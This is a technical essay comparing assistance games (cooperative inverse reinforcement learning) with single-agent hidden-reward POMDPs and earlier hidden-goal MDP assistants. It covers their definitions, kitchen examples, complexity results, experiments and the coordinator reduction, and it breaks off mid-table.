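# Do assistance games add anything to single-agent planning with a hidden human reward?

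## The two models and the three sceptical claims

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing exactly what she wants. It has two players, a human (H) and a robot (R), where "robot" means any assistant, including one that is only software. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and later work builds on their definition. They named it CIRL after inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which a program infers a person's reward function by watching them act. They offered the game as a formal version of the value alignment problem, which is how to make a machine's actions serve people's actual purposes.

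Two facts give reason to doubt that the game adds much. One can rewrite it as a single-agent planning problem of a type researchers have studied since the 1970s, and by about 2006 researchers had already described assistants that planned around a hidden user goal. Whether either fact shows that the game adds little depends on which single-agent problem one means and what one wants the game for.

### A kitchen with one decision-maker

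*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem in which H and R cook with bread, meat and tomatoes. H wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes), and R does not know which. At every time step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both get a reward of 1 if they produce the meal H wanted and 0 otherwise. H cannot tell R which meal she wants, a rule that mimics the trouble people have in spelling out what they want.

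Suppose R works alone and knows the order is soup. Its problem is then a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step planning. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition distribution (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the kitchen, a state is the number of units of each ingredient on the counter. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and R solves the MDP by finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. This is trivial when R knows the order, because R can prepare whatever the recipe still lacks.

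If R does not know the order, it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The agent receives observations that depend on the state and uses them to maintain a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states. Its plans become conditional on what it observes. For example, R might start with meat, then add bread if H has reached for bread and tomatoes if she has reached for tomatoes.

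The step from an unknown goal to a POMDP is short. Write $\theta$ for the reward parameter, here either "sandwich" or "soup", and count it as part of the state. The full state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, where R sees the counter $s$ but not $\theta$, and $\theta$ never changes. R's observations are H's actions $a^H$. If H follows a known policy $\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, then R's own action $a^R$ leads to the next state and the next observation with probability

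$$P(s', \theta', a^H \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \mathbb{1}[\theta' = \theta],$$

where $T$ describes the kitchen and the last factor is 1 if $\theta$ has stayed the same and 0 otherwise. R's designer knows every term on the right before planning starts, so any POMDP algorithm applies. The name for this problem here is the hidden-reward POMDP. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, call it an assistance POMDP and credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing the equivalence.

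R updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old probability of each $\theta$ by the probability that H would have acted as she did under that $\theta$, and then rescales so that the total is 1:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\tilde\theta} \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \tilde\theta)\, b(\tilde\theta)}.$$

Suppose R thinks H is equally likely to want a sandwich or soup, then sees her prepare bread. If H picks at random among the units her recipe needs, she takes bread with probability 2/3 when she wants a sandwich and 1/4 when she wants soup, so R's belief in the sandwich rises from 1/2 to 8/11 (about 0.73). If H starts with bread for either meal, the belief stays at 1/2. If she starts with bread for a sandwich but with tomatoes for soup, it rises to 1. R sees the same action in each case but reaches a different belief, because the update depends on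 what H would have done had she wanted the other meal.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) single out this dependence of R's belief on H's entire policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. The dependence causes no trouble while H's policy is fixed, because the designer writes the policy into R's update rule once and the rule never changes.

### The same kitchen with two

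The game keeps all of this machinery except the fixed policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

$S$ is the set of world states, $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot, and $T$ is the transition distribution, which now depends on both players' actions. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. The reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ maps a state, both actions and a parameter to a number that both players receive; the superscript $R$ refers to the robot, not to this function. $P_0$ is the joint prior distribution over the initial state and $\theta$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

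Both players know the prior, both see the current state at every step, and both see each other's actions after choosing their own. Only H sees $\theta$. Other versions change the timing. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, for example, let R see H's action before choosing its own. H needs the prior, even though she knows $\theta$, because she can't predict how her actions will change R's belief without knowing where that belief starts. In the published NIPS reviews of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an anonymous referee objected that H knows what she wants and so has no need of a distribution over it, and suggested reading $P_0$ simply as R's prior belief.

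A policy pair $(\pi^H, \pi^R)$ fixes how both players behave. In general each policy may depend on the whole history of states and actions, and H's may depend on $\theta$ as well. The value of a pair is the expected sum of discounted rewards,

$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

averaged over the prior and over any chance in the kitchen or the policies. R's best response to a given $\pi^H$ is the $\pi^R$ that maximises $J$ while $\pi^H$ stays fixed, and H's best response to a given $\pi^R$ is the mirror image. An optimal policy pair maximises $J$ over both policies at once. It represents the most that H and R could achieve if they agreed on everything before H learned $\theta$, and researchers still use it as the yardstick: Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, measure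 an assistant's shortfall against the optimal joint policies in hindsight.

R's best response to a fixed human policy can earn much less than an optimal pair of policies, even in the kitchen example. Suppose the cooks have two time steps and move simultaneously, R starts with an even prior over the two meals, there is no discounting, and any surplus ingredient spoils the dish. Suppose also that H always starts with bread. Soup needs four units, two of them tomatoes, so both players must contribute at both steps, and R must add at least one tomato because H uses her first step on bread. Any tomato ruins a sandwich. H's first move is the same for both meals, and R must choose its second move before seeing hers, so R has to guess which meal she wants, and its best response earns 1/2 on average.

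H could instead start with bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup, while R starts with meat. If R saw bread, it does nothing at the second step and H adds the other slice. If R saw tomatoes, it adds the bread and H adds the remaining tomatoes. They make the right meal every time and get a reward of 1, the most any pair can get, so this pair is optimal. The gap depends on the timing, because the human who always starts with bread would lose nothing if R could see H's second action before choosing its own.

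R's half of the optimal pair is a best response to H's half. This is true of any optimal pair, because if either player could do better by changing policy alone, the pair would not be optimal. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that optimal policy pairs are Nash equilibria, meaning that each policy is a best response to the other. So a designer who happened to write the second human's policy into a hidden-reward POMDP would get an equally good robot. But two policies can be best responses to each other without being an optimal pair. One example is a human who always starts with bread and a robot that makes meat and then stops, whatever it sees. They serve a perfect sandwich half the time and never make soup.

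The one remaining difference between the models is that H's policy is an input to the hidden-reward POMDP but part of the solution to the game. In their kitchen example, Malik and colleagues say that R has a POMDP if H chooses from her recipe and the state of the counter alone, and that the two of them have a game once her choices take R's behaviour into account. This wording is slightly too strict, because a fixed policy can also react to the robot. If H always snatches the bread away when R reaches for a third slice, and R's designer knows this in advance, the habit can go into the POMDP with the rest of her policy, together with whatever history it depends on. The model becomes a game when H's policy isn't specified in advance and has to come out of the optimisation.

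Some papers blur this distinction. Laidlaw and colleagues restrict H to policies that depend only on the state and $\theta$, and cite the 2016 CIRL paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has that form. But the corollary in that paper guarantees only an optimal pair of policies that depends on the current state and R's belief, so the human may act differently when R is nearly sure of the soup than when it is not. Laidlaw and colleagues then fix a human policy and look for the best response to it, so the problem they solve at that stage is a hidden-reward POMDP, though they call it an assistance game.

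### What a sceptic might claim

The doubts about assistance games amount to three claims. These are easy to confuse, but one can be true while another is false. For example, the game could be equivalent to a POMDP and still have been new in 2016, or it could be a distinct mathematical object that is useless to robot designers.

The **formal claim** is that assistance games are nothing more than POMDPs, because they reduce to them. "Reduce" has two meanings here. If H's policy is fixed, R's side of the game becomes the hidden-reward POMDP. If both policies are left open, the game can be recast as a different POMDP, faced by a coordinator who sees only what both players see and prescribes behaviour for both, including what H should do under each possible $\theta$. Nobody in the kitchen holds that position. Whether the formal claim is true depends on whether one of these POMDPs preserves everything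 that people use the game to study, including H's incentive to pick one policy over another and the chance that H and R fail to coordinate. A proof that the optimal values agree therefore doesn't establish the claim, because it bears on how to compute a solution but not on who could carry it out. In his dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) accepts only the computational part of the claim. He describes assistance games as "computationally similar" to POMDPs, but holds that they also capture the human's capacity to behave strategically.

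The **sufficiency claim** is that planning against a fixed human model yields all the robot behaviour worth having, so a designer does not need the game. It would be true if a robot that plans against a model of H estimated from people's actual behaviour served them as well as any robot derived from the game. It would fail if people changed their behaviour once they had a robot to instruct, and a robot built around the old behaviour then missed what they were telling it. In the kitchen example, this can lose half of the available reward, though a toy problem with two recipes is no guide to the size of the loss among real cooks. One version of the claim is trivially true, because some fixed model always suffices, namely H's half of an optimal pair. This version is of little use to a designer, who would still have to find that half.

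Filan (2021) asked Hadfield-Menell in an interview whether to study the equilibria of CIRL or to fix a relatively simple human policy. Hadfield-Menell saw the main value of equilibrium analysis in finding the limits of what a human can communicate about her goals. He also said, partly in the sceptic's favour, that a person's policy is not arbitrary or controllable but limited by biology and upbringing. Against the sceptic, he mentioned people who avoid clicking on an item because they know a click will make the recommender system show them more of the same. These people choose their actions based on what a machine will infer, and a model fitted to users who click on whatever they like would get their preferences wrong.

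The **priority claim** is that the reward-uncertainty framing of 2016 relabelled earlier assistant models. Laidlaw and colleagues come close to supporting it when they write that Fern and colleagues (2014) and the CIRL paper both introduced assistance games, which Fern and colleagues called "hidden-goal MDPs". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the same work by Fern and colleagues and treat it as a special case of their own, with a goal state in place of $\theta$. For them, the key difference is that Fern and colleagues model the human as part of the environment, which leaves out her incentive to teach. Two of the NIPS referees did question the paper's novelty, one calling the contribution "doubtful" and the other finding the theory "quite straightforward", but neither based the objection on earlier assistants or on the reduction to a POMDP. The priority claim would be true if the earlier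 models already had a robot that plans under uncertainty about the reward it serves, and if the 2016 paper changed only the vocabulary. It would be false if the paper added something the earlier models lacked, and the obvious candidate is the human as a second decision-maker. If that is the only addition, the sceptic is wrong about the game but can still be right that the reward uncertainty was not new.

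## Assistants that planned around a hidden user goal before 2016

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (Boger, Poupart and colleagues, 2005) used a POMDP to plan how the COACH system should prompt people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands. Professional caregivers judged the resulting policies useful. As Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, the user's goal was always clean hands, so COACH did not have to infer it, and the only hidden variable was whether the user's responsiveness was low or high.

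Fern and colleagues at Oregon State University instead treated the user's goal as hidden. They called their model an "assistant POMDP" in a 2006 workshop paper and a 2007 conference paper, both with the same title as the 2014 article. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced the name "hidden-goal MDP" in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* and proved many of the results below.

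### The hidden-goal MDP

A hidden-goal MDP is a tuple

$$\langle S, G, A, A', T, R, \pi, I_S, I_G \rangle.$$

$S$ is the set of world states, which H and R both see, and $G$ is a finite set of possible goals, such as the dishes H might want to cook. $A$ contains H's actions and $A'$ contains R's. $T(s, g, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$, by H or R, leads from $s$ to $s'$ when the goal is $g$, and $R(s, g, a)$ is the reward for that action. The first state comes from the distribution $I_S$ and the goal from $I_G$. H's policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each of her actions in each state under each goal. The designer has to supply both $\pi$ and $T$.

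H's goal stays the same throughout an episode. H and R take turns, one action each, and R can pass by doing nothing. In the 2007 version, R could take several actions in a row before passing. R tries to maximise the expected total reward for both players' actions, and Fern and colleagues define all rewards from H's point of view. R sees the states and H's actions but not her goal. Its policy therefore depends on the whole history, because any of H's earlier actions may be evidence of her goal.

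H's policy is memoryless, meaning it depends only on the current state and the goal. It need not be optimal in any sense. H can still react to R through the state, for instance by walking through a door R has opened. But she cannot take account of what R has seen her do or what R believes unless the designer includes that in the state.

For R, this is a POMDP with state space $S \times G$, where R observes the state in $S$ but not the goal in $G$. R updates its belief about the goal exactly as in the hidden-reward POMDP, with $g$ in place of $\theta$.

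In practice the designer doesn't know $\pi$, so Fern and colleagues estimate it. They remove R's actions from the environment and compute $Q(s, a, g)$, the value to H of taking action $a$ and then doing as well as she can alone. They initially assume that H picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(K \cdot Q(s, a, g))$, where a larger $K$ means fewer mistakes. R therefore begins by treating H as a slightly noisy isolated expert, a person who pursues her own task reward and ignores what R learns from watching her. The model stays fixed within an episode, but R can adjust it afterwards to fit what H did, so it may drift towards how she behaves with an assistant present.

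### Why the planning problem is hard

A POMDP whose hidden part never changes is, in the worst case, as hard to solve as any other. Fern and Tadepalli show that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether R has a policy that reaches a given expected reward within a horizon proportional to the size of the problem's description, even if every action has a deterministic effect. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any of them. For ordinary POMDPs with deterministic effects, the same question is only NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier. In a hidden-goal MDP with deterministic effects, H's policy still introduces randomness.

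The proof turns logical formulas into assistance problems. An example is the formula "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that ($x$ or $y$) and (not $x$ or not $y$)", where $x$ and $y$ are each true or false. H's goal is one of the two bracketed clauses, picked at random and hidden from R. H sets $x$ by tossing a coin, R sees the result and sets $y$, and the reward is 1 if H's clause is true. R can always get the reward by making $y$ the opposite of $x$, which makes both clauses true.

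Now suppose R has to set $y$ before H tosses the coin. The matching formula, "there is a $y$ such that for every $x$...", is false, and R's best policy earns only 3/4 on average. For longer formulas of this kind, deciding whether R can always earn 1 is the same as deciding whether the formula is true, which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

H's coin tosses do not depend on which clause she holds, so R learns nothing about her goal by watching them. Fern and Tadepalli call such problems "quite pathological" compared with those a real assistant would face, since people pursuing a goal usually reveal it through their actions. They therefore looked for a narrower model in which H's behaviour is informative.

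### Helper actions and a bound on wrong guesses

In their helper-action MDP, each action $a_i$ of H has a matching helper action $h_i$ of R, such as opening a door that H would otherwise have to open. If R performs $h_i$ and H then takes $a_i$, the reward is 1. After R performs $h_i$, H always takes $a_i$ if she finds it acceptable for her goal in that state. Otherwise she takes an action she does find acceptable, and there is no penalty. R's help doesn't change where her actions lead. These conditions exclude people who act aimlessly, people who ignore good help, and help that does harm.

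Optimal planning is still PSPACE-complete if the environment is random, but a simple rule does nearly as well. R keeps a list $C$ of the goals that are consistent with everything H has done so far. It then offers the helper action that suits the largest share of the list, weighted by the prior:

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\max_i \; I_G\big(C \cap G(s, a_i)\big),$$

where $G(s, a_i)$ is the set of goals for which H finds $a_i$ acceptable in state $s$. The rule is myopic. R considers only whether H will accept the next offer and never acts to find out more about her goal.

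An assistant that knew the goal would have every offer accepted, so R's regret, its shortfall against that assistant, is the number of offers that H rejects. Fern and Tadepalli prove that the expected regret is at most the entropy of the goal distribution,

$$-\sum_{g \in G} I_G(g) \log_2 I_G(g).$$

The proof shows that each rejection removes at least half of the prior weight remaining on the list. If the offered action suited goals with at least half of that weight, H's refusal rules them all out, because she would have accepted under any of them. If it suited less than half, the action she took instead can't suit more, or R would have offered it, so less than half of the weight survives. After $n$ rejections, the list's weight is at most $2^{-n}$. H's real goal $g$ never leaves the list, so $n$ can't exceed $\log_2(1/I_G(g))$, and the average of this bound over all goals is the entropy.

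Suppose H wants one of eight resources, all equally likely, and each lies at the end of its own corridor. The entropy is $\log_2 8 = 3$, so she rejects at most three doors on the way. How many she rejects depends on the layout:

- If the corridors fork evenly, from eight to four to two to one, R has an even chance of being wrong at each of three forks, whatever policy it uses. H rejects 1.5 doors on average and three at worst.
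- If the corridors branch off a main passage one at a time, R should keep opening the door straight ahead. The first rejection tells it exactly which resource H wants, so she never rejects more than one door, and the average is 7/8.

Fern and Tadepalli also used the even layout to prove that no policy can guarantee an expected regret below half of $\log_2 |G|$. They did not close the gap between this lower bound and the entropy bound. R doesn't need the right prior either. If it treats all eight resources as equally likely, H never rejects more than three doors, however often she wants each resource.

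These results are good evidence for the sufficiency claim in the settings they cover. R loses at most three doors per errand even though its model of H is fixed and H does not teach it, so H could recover at most those three by deliberately signaling her goal. The bound depends on wrong guesses carrying no penalty and on H's ordinary steps differing between goals. Fern and Tadepalli have no comparable guarantee for hidden-goal MDPs in general.

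### Tests with doors, recipes and folders

Fern and colleagues tried their assistants on twelve computer science graduate students who played two simple computer games. The experimenters assigned the goals and hid them from R. According to the workshop paper, they assigned goals because people in earlier informal trials had changed theirs halfway through. They could not also collect data on unassisted play, so they compared each participant's number of actions with the fewest a perfect player would need without help. This comparison understates the benefit to players who make mistakes.

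The assistants in these games did not use the rule from the entropy theorem. They scored each action by its value if R knew the goal, averaged over R's current belief:

$$\text{score}(s, a) = \sum_g P(g)\, Q_g(s, a).$$

Here $Q_g(s, a)$ is the value to R of taking action $a$ and then helping as well as possible with goal $g$. This rule is also myopic, because it scores each action as if R would know the goal for certain right after taking it. The experiments compared versions that approximated $Q_g$ in different ways, for instance by simulating R acting once and H then finishing the task alone.

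In the doorman game, participants fetched wood, food or gold on a grid of 49 squares with doors between them, and R could open one door after each action a participant took. The better version of R saved 55% of the actions on average, and the other saved 51%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%. Even an assistant that knew the goal would have saved only 78%, because participants always had to open the first door themselves.

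The kitchen game had eight recipes and six ingredients on two shelves. R could fetch, mix and heat ingredients, but if it fetched the wrong one the participant had to put it back, so this was not a helper-action MDP. The better version of R saved 64% on average and the other 54%. In the workshop paper's earlier kitchen, which had seven recipes, R saved only about 40%. Many of those recipes shared ingredients, and R often waited rather than risk fetching the wrong one.

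Fern and colleagues also tested in simulation whether R would do better by looking further ahead. In the doorman game, the deepest search raised the saving from 54% to 62% but took over 80 times as much computing time per action. In the kitchen, it made no significant difference. The simulated users followed exactly the policy R assumed when planning, which should have favoured the search. R gained little in these games from planning how to learn about the goal, because the users' own actions soon revealed it.

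The folder test used real data and a simulated user. An existing program, the folder predictor of Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich, suggested three folders whenever someone opened or saved a file. It went straight to its top suggestion, so the user needed no clicks if that folder was correct and one click if either of the others was. Fern and colleagues replayed 810 requests over 226 folders, and the simulated user accepted a suggestion whenever it shortened her path to the right folder.

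| Average clicks to reach the right folder | One prediction per request | New predictions after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Previously used folders and their parents only | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

The top left figure is for the original predictor and the bottom right is for the hidden-goal assistant, which needed about 10% fewer clicks. The default suggestions in Windows needed 2.6 clicks, so most of the improvement over them came from the original predictor. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2006), a short follow-up subtitled "Evaluation, Open Problems and Extensions", also reports how the number of clicks varied. The hidden-goal assistant eliminated searches of more than six clicks, but the original predictor's first guess was more often the right folder.

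None of these tests measured whether people act differently in order to inform an assistant. The simulated file user was built in a way that made this impossible, and Fern and colleagues report only that some of the students took the same path whatever R did, while others were more flexible. The savings show that a robot with a fixed human model can be useful, but no test included a robot derived from a game for comparison.

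### The hidden-goal MDP beside the assistance game

| | Hidden-goal MDP | Assistance game (CIRL) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from R | goal $g$, from a finite set | parameter $\theta$, from any set |
| Reward | $R(s, g, a)$, shared | $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, shared |
| Transitions | may depend on the goal | do not depend on $\theta$ |
| Timing | H and R alternate | H and R act at once |
| Prior | separate for state and goal | joint over state and $\theta$ |
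| Total reward | plain sum up to a horizon | discounted sum |
| H's policy | given, memoryless, possibly poor | not given; part of the solution |
| Solution | a policy for R | a policy for each player |

Hidden-goal MDPs and assistance games differ little in the human objectives they can represent. A goal in a hidden-goal MDP need not be a state that H wants to reach. Fern and colleagues say that goals can have an arbitrary effect on the reward function, so $g$ can simply label one of finitely many reward functions. For example, one label could stand for a cook who wants dinner fast and another for a cook who hates waste. Their experiments didn't use this freedom, since every goal was an object to fetch, a dish to finish or a folder to reach. The remaining difference is that the reward parameter $\theta$ in an assistance game can also vary continuously.

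Both models also have a shared reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce CIRL partly as a correction to inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot that watches someone make coffee might end up trying to get coffee for itself. They want the robot to pursue the human's reward on her behalf. Fern and colleagues had made much the same distinction between imitation and assistance, remarking that a secretary learns about the boss in order to help her, not to replace her.

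Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the hidden-goal MDP a special case of CIRL. This is true for most rows of the table, sometimes after a small change. CIRL can represent turn-taking if the state records whose turn it is and the other player's action has no effect. It can represent a finite horizon if the state also counts the steps. Goal-dependent transitions do not fit the CIRL definition, because its transition function $T$ does not depend on $\theta$, but Fern and colleagues expect many applications not to need them.

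The serious mismatch is $\pi$, because the definition of a CIRL game does not include a given human policy. Deleting $\pi$ leaves a proper game but changes the answers. In the coin-tossing problem where R moves first, R could earn only 3/4. If H may choose $x$ instead of tossing a coin, R can set $y$ to false and H can set $x$ to true whenever her clause is "$x$ or $y$", so they earn 1 every time with the same states, goals and rewards.

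Helper-action MDPs don't make sense without H's policy $\pi$. They reward only the offers H accepts, and Fern and Tadepalli assume that $\pi$ takes care of everything else she wants. If H were free to maximise that reward, she would walk through whichever door R opened and might never fetch anything.

Suppose the shared reward includes a penalty for departing from $\pi$ that is larger than anything H could gain by doing so. Then in every optimal policy pair, H follows $\pi$ and R plays a best response to it. (If $\pi$ is random, $\theta$ can include H's coin tosses, drawn in advance.) In this contrived sense, the special-case statement holds for any hidden-goal MDP whose transitions don't depend on the goal. But the reward in such a game no longer describes what H wants, and the penalty removes the incentive to teach that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the game to capture.

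The hidden-goal MDP is more accurately called a best-response problem inside an assistance game. R faces this problem once H's policy is fixed, whether or not that policy is a good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise classify ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as R's best response to a human who demonstrates a task as if no robot were there. Researchers kept using the older model after 2016. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) treats helping a person with an unknown goal as a hidden-goal MDP, again with a given user policy.

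Fern and colleagues wrote that their model assumes a human who is "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant", an assumption already present in the 2006 workshop paper. They contrasted it with the interactive POMDP of Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, in which each agent models the other's beliefs. In that setting R would have to estimate both H's goal and what H thinks R believes, which may in turn depend on what she thinks R believes about her. An interactive POMDP is more general than an ordinary POMDP and much harder to solve. An oblivious human has no beliefs about R, so R doesn't have to estimate them. In both the 2007 paper and the 2014 article, Fern and colleagues wrote that it would be interesting to relax the assumption without making the model intractable. Neither paper offers a model in which H chooses her actions because of what R will learn from them.

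## How the coordinator reduction works and what it computes

If H chooses her actions partly for what R will learn from them, a designer can't settle one player's policy before the other's. What R should conclude when H reaches for a slice of bread depends on when she would reach for one, which should itself depend on what R would conclude. Control theorists had long faced the same circularity in sensor networks and power grids, where several controllers pursue one goal but have different information. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) describes two established ways to deal with it and proposes a third.

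In the "person-by-person" approach, the analyst fixes every controller's strategy except one and finds the best response for that controller. Repeating this for each controller in turn until nobody can improve alone gives a set of mutual best responses, which is not necessarily the best joint strategy. Solving a hidden-reward POMDP amounts to one step of this procedure, in which H's policy stays fixed and R responds. In the "designer's approach", a single planner chooses everyone's strategy in advance. This finds the best joint strategy, but at every step the planner has to search over functions of everything each controller might have seen. The common-information approach of Nayyar and colleagues also plans for everyone at once, but it shrinks the search by using the information all the controllers share.

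### Planning from what both players can see

Nayyar and colleagues introduce the idea with a one-step problem. Two controllers see a shared signal, each also sees a private signal, and each then chooses an action. Every signal and action has two possible values. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of signals a controller might see, so each controller has 16 strategies, which makes 256 pairs. A coordinator who sees only the shared signal could instead tell each controller what to do for each value of its private signal. There are four such instructions per controller, so the coordinator compares 16 pairs of instructions for each value of the shared signal, or 32 in all. The coordinator still finds the best pair of strategies, because the instructions for one value of the shared signal don't affect what happens when the other value occurs.

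When the problem has many steps, the coordinator sees at each step whatever has become common knowledge, updates its belief about everything else, and issues new instructions. Nayyar and colleagues show that the coordinator faces a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the state of the world and everything the controllers know privately. Their proof requires that the controllers never forget anything they once shared.

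In a CIRL game, the only private information is $\theta$. The coordinator's instruction to H is therefore a decision rule $\delta$, which assigns an action $\delta(\theta)$ to each possible $\theta$. R has no private information, so its instruction is an action.

| | Hidden-reward POMDP | Coordinator POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | R | an imagined coordinator |
| Hidden state | $(s, \theta)$, with $s$ visible | $(s, \theta)$, with $s$ visible |
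| Action | $a^R$ | $(\delta, a^R)$ |
| Observation | H's action and the next $s$ | H's action and the next $s$ |
| H's policy | an input | part of the solution |

If the coordinator chooses $(\delta, a^R)$, the probability of the next state and observation is

$$P(s', \theta', a^H \mid s, \theta, \delta, a^R) = \mathbb{1}[a^H = \delta(\theta)]\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \mathbb{1}[\theta' = \theta].$$

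This is the formula for the hidden-reward POMDP with the given policy $\pi^H$ replaced by the coordinator's own rule. The belief update changes in the same way:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[\delta(\theta) = a^H]\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\tilde\theta} \mathbb{1}[\delta(\tilde\theta) = a^H]\, b(\tilde\theta)}.$$

The coordinator rules out every $\theta$ for which H would have acted differently, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. It learns nothing more about $\theta$ from the new state of the kitchen, because $T$ depends only on the current state and the two actions.

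The coordinator's best achievable value from state $s$ and belief $b$ is

$$V(s, b) = \max_{\delta,\, a^R} \sum_\theta b(\theta) \Big[ R(s, \delta(\theta), a^R; \theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \delta(\theta), a^R)\, V(s', b') \Big],$$

where $b'$ is the belief after H takes the action $\delta(\theta)$. The rule $\delta$ affects the immediate reward, the next state and the next belief. Its effect on the belief is what makes teaching worthwhile. In a hidden-reward POMDP the designer has already fixed how much each of H's actions reveals, whereas here the maximisation determines it.

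In the earlier two-step kitchen, the coordinator can guarantee the right meal by having R start with meat and H start with bread if the meal is a sandwich or tomatoes if it is soup.

Eight of the coordinator's 64 possible first moves achieve this. In another of these eight, R again starts with meat, but H does nothing if she wants a sandwich and takes bread if she wants soup. Bread now means soup instead of a sandwich. The coordinator can pick either plan because it chooses H's rule and R's interpretation of it together.

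### Theorem 1 and a referee's objection

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the method in Theorem 1 of the CIRL paper. For every CIRL game with states $S$ and reward parameters $\Theta$, there is a single-agent POMDP with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. For any policy pair in the game, this POMDP has a policy that earns the same sum of discounted rewards. They also prove, in Corollary 1, that there is an optimal policy pair in which R's policy depends only on the current state and R's belief, and H's policy depends only on those and $\theta$.

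The theorem, as worded, guarantees that the coordinator can do whatever H and R can do. The reduction also needs the converse, because if the coordinator could earn more than any pair of real players, H and R couldn't carry out its plan. Nayyar and colleagues prove both directions for their general model. Given a set of strategies for the controllers, the coordinator prescribes at each step what those strategies would do after the shared history so far. If the same chance events then occur in both systems, the first actions match, so the next states match, and so on, which makes the total rewards equal. For the converse, each controller works out the coordinator's instruction from the shared history and applies it to its own private information.

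Hadfield-Menell's dissertation gives the argument for the reduction in CIRL. The coordinator reproduces a human policy $\pi^H$ after a history $h$ by issuing the rule $\delta(\theta) = \pi^H(\theta; h)$, and it reproduces R's policy by issuing R's action. Conversely, H and R reproduce the coordinator's policy by each running a copy of it. R takes the action meant for it, and H takes the action the rule assigns to her $\theta$.

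When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues submitted the paper to NIPS in 2016, an anonymous referee objected to the part about R, calling the proof "either wrong or not clear enough". The referee thought the sentence "R can also simulate C", where C is the coordinator, seemed to contradict the definition of C's actions, which include a decision rule for H. Another referee asked for a formal definition of the coordinator POMDP and pointed out that the paper and its supplement described its states differently.

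The objection exposes a gap in the explanation but not an error in the theorem. R needs to compute the coordinator's whole action but carry out only its own part, using H's rule to interpret what she does. The proof also requires H to compute the same rule, which a sentence about R alone doesn't establish. The main text of the published paper describes the coordinator informally, without the definition the other referee wanted, and leaves the proofs to the supplement. The proof in the dissertation has both R and H simulate the coordinator, which answers the objection.

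Corollary 1 then follows from the standard fact that an optimal POMDP policy needs only the current belief. R sees everything the coordinator sees, so R's belief is the coordinator's belief, and H can calculate it too. H therefore acts on $(s, b, \theta)$ and R acts on $(s, b)$, and neither has to remember earlier states and actions.

This result concerns the two policies together. Nayyar and colleagues point out that the person-by-person approach can't establish it, because a controller whose partner reacts to the whole history may need the whole history to respond well. Suppose H refuses to touch the tomatoes whenever R reached for the bread first. R then has to remember who reached first, even though the slice on the counter looks the same either way.

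### Fewer hidden states, more actions

CIRL is a special case of the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, in which several players share a reward but each receives private observations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a proof by Bernstein and colleagues that solving a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and general algorithms for the hardest of them take doubly exponential time. A coordinator for a general Dec-POMDP has to keep track of every player's private observation history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. In CIRL, it only has to keep track of $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an "exponential decrease in the complexity of the reduced problem".

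They also concede that the reduced problem has a much larger action space. The coordinator chooses one of H's actions for every $\theta$, so it has

$$|A^R| \cdot |A^H|^{|\Theta|}$$

actions. In the kitchen, each player has four actions. With two recipes, H has $4^2 = 16$ decision rules, and pairing each with one of R's four actions gives 64. (Hadfield-Menell prints 32 for this example, but his own formula gives 64.) If the counter holds at most two units of each ingredient, it has 27 possible states, and the numbers grow as follows:

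| Recipes | Hidden states | Decision rules for H | Coordinator's actions | R's actions if H's policy is given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 16 | 64 | 4 |
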